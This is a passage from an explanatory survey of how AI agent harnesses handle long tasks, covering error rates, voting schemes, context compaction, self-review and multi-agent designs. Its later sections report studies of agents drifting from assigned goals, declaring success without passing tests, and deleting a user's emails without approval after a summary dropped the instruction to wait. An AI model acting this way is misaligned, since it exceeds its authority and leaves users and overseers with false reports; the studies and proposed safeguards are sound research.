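The human results in METR's data do not fit a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so at a constant rate they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that counts each doubling of the time as one half-life.) People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

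In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate for agents too. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

where S(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, λ sets the overall scale, and κ describes how the failure rate changes. It is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. This makes a large difference at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of one hour, an agent would reach 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds under a constant rate, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if κ is 0.6. A third type of curve fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

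If an agent's failure rate fell as it worked through a task, that would be an argument against splitting the task, because every fresh agent would start again at the high early rate (*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a 2026 forum post). However, METR's curves do not establish that the rate falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others.

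Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of four hours on the easy half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. It would complete 55% of one-hour tasks. Squaring that predicts 30% for two-hour tasks, but the true figure is 38%, because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each one. Researchers have to check the individual steps to find out whether the failure rate changes within a task.

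### Following a plan without mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Longer attempts would fail more often even if accuracy on each turn stayed constant, but the models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

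To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when the record was entirely correct, but made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of errors with another error.

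Qwen3 models trained to reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning did not remove it. Models without this training did better when the harness kept only the most recent turns in the context. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well, because the checking used up context and sometimes introduced new errors.

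The pattern may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated traces of failed attempts and found something similar in roughly 48% of those from ALFWorld, 33% from a simulated online shop and 20% from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. These are rough estimates, since deciding which step in a trace was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

Lengthening a task can also make a model less reliable on the early steps. Zhao had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B calculate a chain of numbers, using a multiplication and an addition to get each number from the previous one. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version added 24 more after them. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. After later experiments, Zhao attributed most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in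 the prompt, which added just 144 tokens.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th number, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. The fresh start made the steps more reliable, which is the opposite of what a falling failure rate would imply. But a fresh start needs a correct intermediate result, so the harness has to be able to check it. Both studies used artificial arithmetic, and Zhao's models were small, so the size of the effect on other tasks is unknown.

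### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether failures on long tasks show that models cannot reason. Their main example was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The player can use a third peg but may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

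The Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

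Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models received a score of zero for failing to solve it. This objection is decisive for those cases, but it does not affect the results on Towers of Hanoi.

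Lawsen argued that models knew how to solve Towers of Hanoi but stopped listing moves to save space. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A corrected version of Lawsen's reply acknowledges that the token limit itself explains little. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 disks, but most models failed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they almost always succeeded, though there were few trials.

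A working program shows that a model knows the method. Listing the moves also tests whether it can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake. A model that cannot correct itself has to get 99.93% of its moves right to complete the ten-disk puzzle even half the time. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models in Apple's tests followed the correct method for many moves before going wrong, which suggests that they failed at execution rather than planning. Newer models can also keep going for longer, and in Corrêa and colleagues' tests they produced plans of more than 200 steps.

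### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the same puzzle to test whether a harness can make execution reliable without a better model. They chose 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. The harness makes a fresh call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
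2. If the answer is too long or has the wrong format, the harness discards it and calls the model again.
3. The harness repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
4. The harness passes the winning position on to the next step.

The strategy leaves the model little to decide. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The prompt records no move before the last one, so a history of mistakes cannot build up in the context.

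To estimate how well the voting works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. Each vote is then correct with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Any series of votes that puts the correct answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes exchanged, that puts the wrong answer *k* ahead. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, so the probability that the correct answer wins is

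P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *k* = 1, the harness accepts the first answer and the formula gives *p*. For all *s* steps, the probability of success is

P(task) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it has almost no chance of completing a million moves. If an answer needs a lead of two votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. The harness would then make about one wrong decision on average over the whole task, and none 35% of the time. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99.9%.

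| Per-step success rate | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Smallest lead for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 8 |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 3 |

For a target success probability *t*, the required lead is

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), rounded up

The lead in votes that an answer needs at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is right 90% of the time and the target is a 95% chance of completing the whole task without error, a task of 1,000 steps needs a lead of five votes, and a task of a million steps needs a lead of eight.

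Each vote moves the correct answer ahead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) valid votes. If a call costs *c* and a share *v* of the answers pass the checks, then

total cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*v*(2*p* − 1))

At 99.9% accuracy per step and a lead of three, the 20-disk puzzle would take about 3.15 million calls if the harness discarded hardly any answers.

### The million-step run

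Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on random moves and used the formulas to project the cost. Some small models without extended reasoning were about as reliable per move as more advanced ones. The researchers chose OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. In two independent runs on the same sample of 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

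The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error when each winning answer needed a three-vote lead and answers were limited to 750 tokens. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of votes, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after that.

One move took 18 votes to decide. Some answers put disk 13 on the stack that had disk 14 at the bottom, as if disk 14 were at the top. Two wrong candidates proposed this illegal move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so the harness counted their votes separately. The correct answer eventually won, but winning would have been harder if the wrong answers had matched.

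Discarding answers helped mainly by reducing shared mistakes like this one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. However, rejecting long and malformed answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is where voting is weakest.

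### How many steps to put in one call

A call could also cover several steps. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that covering *m* steps per call multiplies the cost by 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per step, because a vote is useful only if the whole series of steps is right or nearly right. At 99.9% accuracy, putting ten steps in a call adds less than 1% to the cost, while 1,000 steps multiply it by 2.7 and 10,000 by about 22,000.

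This estimate leaves out the fixed cost of sending the instructions with every call, so with a reliable model, ten moves per call could be cheaper than one. However, the formula assumes that *p* stays the same in longer calls, and Zhao found that it can fall. A developer can measure *p* on a sample of steps at several sizes and compare the projected costs, much as the MAKER team did when choosing a model.

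### What voting cannot fix

The MAKER run tested execution under favourable conditions. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. A short program could have produced the same moves almost immediately, but they chose the puzzle because they could measure errors precisely over a very long task.

In another, smaller test, the agents split the work themselves. Some agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem, others solved the parts, and others voted on the proposals and results. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is unusually tidy, since each problem has one correct answer and a known way to divide it up.

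Voting suits narrow questions, such as which file contains the export code. Many other tasks have more than one correct answer. Two agents that fix the invoice bug may write different code that works equally well, and a harness that counts only identical answers would treat them as disagreeing. Tests are a better way to choose between two programs.

Voting also requires the correct answer to be more common than any wrong one. When there are two possible answers, voting makes a model that is right less than half the time even less reliable. Repeated calls may also lack the same information. In the invoice example, if the prompt does not include the list of published versions, every call may propose the version number that is already taken, and voting will then select it.

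Sinha and colleagues found only a small benefit from majority voting on their running-total task, even when the votes together used as many tokens as written reasoning would have. Their voting model, Gemma3 12B, answered directly, whereas the model in MAKER worked through each move in writing. This may partly explain the different results, but nobody has tested the two methods on the same task.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines the assumption that errors are independent, using tasks in which agents approve or reject a proposal, such as a worked solution to a maths problem or a short program that may contain a bug. As the title indicates, how strongly the agents' errors are correlated depends on whether the proposal is good or bad, which affects how many votes a committee should require. A developer who measures agreement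 only on correct programs could therefore misjudge how well the vote will catch faulty ones.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which splitting a task and cross-checking the parts keeps errors from building up. The paper cites MAKER as an example, but describes the match as only structural. The theory relies on checks that settle an answer with certainty, while MAKER's voting only makes the correct answer likely to win.

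Finally, under the formula *p*ˢ, any error makes the whole task fail. This is appropriate for a payment the agent cannot reverse, but too strict for most work on an unreleased program. A coding agent that introduces a bug can run the tests, read the error message and try again, so a mistake may add a few steps without ending the task.

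## Carrying out the plan and correcting it

Whether an agent notices and fixes its mistakes depends largely on the harness, which controls what the model sees at each step, what it keeps from the result and how it checks that result.

### One step from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent has reached the third step of the invoice fix, correcting the export code. The harness first assembles the context, which should include the step, the overall goal, any rules the user has set, and the earlier results the step depends on, such as which file contains the export code and which test currently fails. It can leave out the other files the agent opened while searching.

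When the executor finishes, it returns a short result, such as "corrected the loop that skipped the last invoice". The harness saves this in a notes file, along with any decision that later steps must follow. For example, the agent may have decided to leave the spreadsheet's column order unchanged because another program reads it. If that decision exists only in the trace, the agent may lose it once the harness shortens the context.

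The harness then checks the result, preferably by running the tests itself. Some harnesses also use a model for this. In Task-Decoupled Planning (Li et al.), a supervisor model marks the current subtask as completed, failed or in need of more steps after every action.

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Retrying makes sense if the cause is probably temporary, as when a download times out. If the result contradicts something the plan assumed, for example because the version number is already taken, the same action will fail again and the agent has to replan. It should stop and report the problem if it reaches its limit on time or money, if the goal looks impossible, or if the next action needs permission it doesn't have.

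Retrying is riskier when an action has effects outside the agent's own workspace. If the connection drops while the agent is publishing the new version, the publication may still have succeeded, so the agent should check which version is current before trying again.

An agent can often replan one subtask without changing the others. In one of Li and colleagues' test cases, an agent planning a trip to Illinois found no return flight from Peoria on the right date. The planner rewrote only the transport subtask, to look for other ways to travel, and left the hotel search unchanged.

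### OneDayAgent

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe a harness that combines most of these parts. It handles everyday requests that usually end in a file, such as updating a slide deck with facts from the web. The same language model fills every role:

1. As planner, the model splits the request into one to six subtasks and puts them in order.
2. As executor, it works through one subtask at a time in a ReAct loop. The prompt contains the original request for reference, the current subtask, the available files and the results of earlier subtasks. The executor returns a brief summary and the names of any finished files. Later subtasks receive these but not the full record. The harness allows three attempts at each subtask.
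3. In the synthesis stage, the model combines the summaries and files into a final answer and has to say which subtasks failed.
4. As verifier, it compares the files with the original request.
5. If the verifier finds a defect, a repair loop receives a description of it and corrects the existing files instead of starting again. The harness allows up to three repairs.

In one task, a user wanted a slide deck about the language of flowers revised using Wikipedia, with one slide removed and a new picture. The planner created a research subtask and an editing subtask. The research succeeded, but the editing failed with a file error. The synthesis step reported the failure, the verifier detected that the deck was missing, and the repair loop produced the deck from the material collected in the research subtask.

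Zheng and colleagues tested the harness on AgentIF-OneDay, a set of 104 tasks of this kind, with a separate model grading the results against a list of criteria. They also ran it without splitting, without the final check and its repairs, and without either. The table shows the results with the model GLM-5.2.

| Version | Average score (out of 1) | Tasks with full marks | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task |
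|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 52 | 28 | 28 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 54 | 38 | 46 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 51 | 30 | 29 |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 54 | 52 |

Splitting and checking each added about three points, but together they added only five, probably because they prevent some of the same failures. The final check took much less time than splitting. The case for using both is weaker than the case for using the check alone, since the full version scored 1.7 points more than the version with only the check but took almost twice as long and did worse on 17 of the tasks. Zheng and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores.

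The choice of model mattered more than either part. With four other models, the full harness scored between 0.613 and 0.743, lower than GLM-5.2 scored with both parts switched off.

The final check was also lenient. It passed 95 of the 104 results on the first attempt, but only 58 tasks received full marks, so it accepted at least 37 results that fell short of the benchmark's criteria. This may be partly because the model is instructed to reject work only if the main files are missing or empty, the contents are clearly wrong, or a critical requirement has no corresponding output. Of the nine results it rejected, six passed after repair.

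### Fitting a long task into the context

A long task can produce more text than the model can process at once. Most harnesses deal with this by compaction. When the context is nearly full, the model summarises the work so far, and the harness replaces the old record with the summary. OneDayAgent does this at 90% of its context limit and keeps the original request and the last three rounds word for word.

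Another method is to summarise each subtask as soon as it is finished. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, call the text an agent uses during one attempt its working memory. Their agent names a subgoal, works on it, and then replaces the detailed record with a summary. While it works on subgoal *n*, its context contains

(*g*₁, *s*₁, …, *g*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ₋₁, *g*ₙ, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …)

where each *g* is a subgoal, each *s* is the summary of a finished one, and the *a*s and *o*s are the actions and results for the current subgoal. The agent can call back the full record of an earlier subgoal, for instance to find out why something failed.

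On five types of puzzles and text games, HiAgent raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35% on average. Splitting the task does not explain all of the gain. When Hu and colleagues kept the subgoals but left the full record in the context, the success rate was 20 percentage points lower than HiAgent's. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and newer models may benefit less.

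Task-Decoupled Planning goes further and gives each subtask a separate context from the start. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Li and colleagues' agent produced 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act, an agent that revises one plan for the whole task. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it also answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for Plan-and-Act. On the science experiments in ScienceWorld, it produced 70% to 75% fewer tokens.

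These savings cover only the text the models wrote, not the text they read, and the token comparison leaves out ReAct. Using separate contexts was not consistently more accurate than ReAct, which answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o, ReAct scored 73% and Li and colleagues' agent scored 69%.

Agents can also keep information outside the context, in files they can reread. This may explain why compaction often does little harm. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The choice of threshold made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context at least 15 times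 per run on average at the lowest threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at that threshold, compared with about 0.60 when compaction came later.

No other method clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the model doing the work. Salle and colleagues tried deleting old tool outputs and saving the complete record to a file the agent could consult. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6's results did not clearly change, but GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A developer who wants to save money on summaries therefore has to test the particular combination of models.

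### What summaries leave out

An agent can score well on a task even when its summaries have dropped rules the user set. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the first message set three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Although the summarising prompt explicitly requested lasting constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

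Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the omissions can't explain why.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Summaries lost about 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It can continue without the instruction that a certain folder is off limits. It can also work out from the files what it was building, but it can't recover a prohibition from them unless somebody wrote it there.

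Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found even heavier losses, mostly with smaller models. They inserted constraints into records of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived compaction. When they extracted the constraints into a separate list and attached it to every summary, more than 90% survived. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar method, called constraint pinning. The paper also cites evidence that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even when no compaction has removed them from the context.

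### Why outside checks matter

Asking a model to review its own work is easy, but the review adds no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares models revising their answers with people doing the same. On tasks with a correct answer, the models revised much as if they were generating another answer from scratch.

Models also have trouble catching their own errors. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model may correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in its own earlier output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) isolates this effect by changing only the label that shows who wrote the text. A harness may therefore get a better review by giving the work to a fresh model call as someone else's text.

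Better models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly and repaired 27% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and repaired only 17%. One proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to find by rereading.

Some evidence supports self-review. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time, and the resulting corrections fixed more answers than they broke. But over repeated rounds, the models increasingly failed to recognise the correct answers still under review.

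False alarms matter more as an agent's answers improve. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If 95 of 100 answers are right, it will flag 4 of the 5 wrong answers, but also 19 of the right ones. An agent that rewrites every flagged answer may spoil more right answers than it fixes wrong ones.

A test, a compiler or a database lookup gives the model information it did not have. When the new test for the invoice export fails, its output shows which invoice is missing, so the agent has a specific error to correct. *The Self-Correction Illusion* notes that when models successfully correct their errors without special training, they are usually using a signal from such a source.

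Outside checks have limits too. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 30% of bug fixes that passed their tests behaved differently from the fixes people had written. A test written by the agent is only partly independent of its code, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. If the agent misunderstands the task and writes code that leaves unpaid invoices out of the export, it may also write a test that passes when they are missing.

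Some work, such as a market report, has no test to run, but a harness can still check parts of it by looking up the quoted figures or recalculating the totals. In another method, which *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* adapts, the model writes questions about the facts in its answer, answers each one without seeing the original text, and then compares the new answers with that text.

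### Recognising failures in the trace

The final message often looks the same whether or not the work succeeded, so an investigator needs the trace. The table lists six common failures.

| Failure | Sign in the trace | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the goal | Recent actions serve a purpose that the request does not mention | Compare recent steps with the original request at intervals |
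| Declaring success early | The agent reports success, but no test passed after its last change | Have the harness run the final test |
| Repeating an action | The same call keeps returning the same result | Count identical calls and require a new plan |
| Losing an earlier decision | An action contradicts a recorded decision, often soon after a summary | Keep decisions in a file and return them to the context |
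| Following an outdated plan | A result contradicts the plan, but the next action follows it anyway | State the plan's assumptions and check them against new results |
| Exceeding its authority | The agent takes a restricted action without prior approval | Block the action in the harness until a person approves it |

Agents stop too soon often enough that some tests work around it. On the paper-reproduction tasks, whenever the model replied without using a tool, Salle and colleagues' harness sent a message instructing it to take the next step and saying that it had plenty of time left. This helps an agent that has stopped halfway, but it could push one that has finished into making unnecessary changes. A completion test is therefore safer where one exists.

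Repetition can ruin an agent's whole run. Chen and colleagues discuss Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not prevent them.

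Agents struggle with outdated information even when they have a memory system. In another test that Chen and colleagues describe, facts changed during the work and agents also had to deal with distracting information. Seven systems averaged only 28% accuracy. A notes file should therefore mark old entries as replaced rather than just adding new ones below them.

### Goal drift

An agent can carry out each step competently and still drift from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment firm. They told agents to pursue either high profits or low carbon emissions, then showed them news articles and emails that favoured the other goal without directly ordering them to switch.

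To calculate the drift, the researchers compared the share of the available money that an agent invested in line with its goal, φ, in a run with pressure and in a baseline run without it:

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

If an agent invested 80% of its budget according to the goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift would be 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which described the goal as the agent's only one, greatly reduced drift.

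The task was harder when the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. In general, agents drifted more by keeping old investments than by making new ones. This kind of drift is easy to miss in a trace because it appears as a missing action.

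Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense sentences, the agents increasingly failed to act properly as more replies were replaced. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

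They also tested whether some models drift less because they are better at reminding themselves of the original goal. They had GPT-4o mini continue records that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced in the temporary phase, and had Claude continue GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did after its own records, and Claude drifted more, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

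Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the firmer kind of prompt, and all except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the correct goal and still did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all versions of the experiment.

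This resembles the earlier finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more errors when the record they work from is full of them. It matters for harnesses that start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the work gets difficult. Giving the stronger model the original goal and a checked summary of the current state may be safer than giving it the whole trace.

Drift also depends on the goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were much more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected them. Users might sometimes welcome this, but it makes agents' behaviour harder to predict from their instructions.

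Checking steps one by one may not reveal drift, because each action can look reasonable on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a final check may catch the problem only after the agent has done a lot of work. It proposes training a second model to watch the agent as it works and correct its course.

### Exceeding the authority given

An agent may also take an action the user has not allowed because that action would complete the current step. Wang and colleagues studied such a case after reports that an agent had deleted a user's emails. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and had a tool that could delete emails. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to.

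The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also did so in two of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. In a trace, the investigator would see a deletion with no approval before it, and often a summary that described the task as cleaning up the inbox.

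Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. But a written instruction only influences what the model proposes. If the harness blocks every deletion until the user confirms it, the emails are safe even when the instruction is missing from the context.

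## Dividing the work among several agents

A harness can also run several agents on the same goal. They can work at the same time, and each needs only part of the material in its context. But agents that share a task have to exchange information, which uses tokens, and a message may leave out something the next agent needs. Whether several agents do better than one depends largely on how closely the subtasks are connected.

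### Who exchanges what

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as a single agent if one loop makes all the decisions, even when the model reviews its own work. They compare single agents with three basic ways of organising several agents, and with a hybrid that has an orchestrator but also lets workers contact each other.

| Arrangement | What the agents exchange |
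|---|---|
| Independent workers | Each worker sends its result to a collector and has no contact with the others |
| Orchestrator and workers | The orchestrator sends instructions, and the workers return results for it to check and combine |
| Peers | The agents send each other answers and criticism over several rounds |

Operators of fake accounts can coordinate them in similar ways, which a later section covers.

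An orchestrator's worker usually starts with a fresh context, so it has only the information in its instructions. If the instructions for the invoice bug omit the decision about column order, the worker may reorder the columns and report only that the export works. MAKER's one-step agents avoided this loss of information because the full list of disk positions was small enough to include in each message.

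### How much time parallel work can save

Suppose a company wants its program to export invoices in a new format, and wants to update six unrelated help pages for the same release. The work consists of ten subtasks that take an hour each. An arrow means that the first subtask must be complete before the next can start:

- design the format → write the code → test it → publish
- update six help pages → publish

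| Agents | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 4 |

With three agents, one designs, writes and tests the export while the other two update three help pages each. After three hours, one agent publishes the release. Adding a fourth agent doesn't speed this up, because the four subtasks in the longest chain (design, write, test and publish) have to happen one after another.

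If all the subtasks together take *W* hours and the longest chain takes *L* hours, then *n* agents need at least

max(*W*/*n*, *L*)

hours, plus the time they spend on instructions and results. Adding agents reduces only *W*/*n*. To finish in under four hours, the company would have to shorten the chain itself, for example by having one agent prepare the tests while another writes the code.

### Anthropic's research system

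Research often splits into independent searches. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes an orchestrator that saves its plan outside the context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates workers and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its subtask. The workers search at the same time and report back. The orchestrator either sends out more workers or writes the answer, and a separate agent adds the citations.

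On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Running three to five workers in parallel, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

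A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group of agents used about 15 times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as one agent. The group's higher score may be largely due to this extra token use. In Anthropic's analysis of a public web-research test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the company says that groups work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

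Short instructions caused many of the early problems. When the orchestrator asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, and two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also created as many as 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic added rules to the prompt that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The orchestrator also had to wait for every worker in a batch, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

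Anthropic considered most coding less suitable at the time, because it offered fewer subtasks that agents could do in parallel.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of the arrangement from the effect of using more tokens by giving every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total number of reasoning tokens. They ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with nine models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two columns show how much the success rate rose or fell relative to a single agent's.

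| Task set | One agent's success rate | Independent workers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Software fixes | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Agents working as peers did slightly better than a single agent on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all arrangements and task sets, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

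The traces help explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one worker could read company filings while others studied news and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. When a group of agents did the same task, one looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Only the third subtask was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens.

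Independent workers did badly partly because the collector in Kim and colleagues' setup joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The researchers report that this arrangement amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures in the trace, rather than the increase in failed tasks. Independent workers failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

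Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb: if one agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

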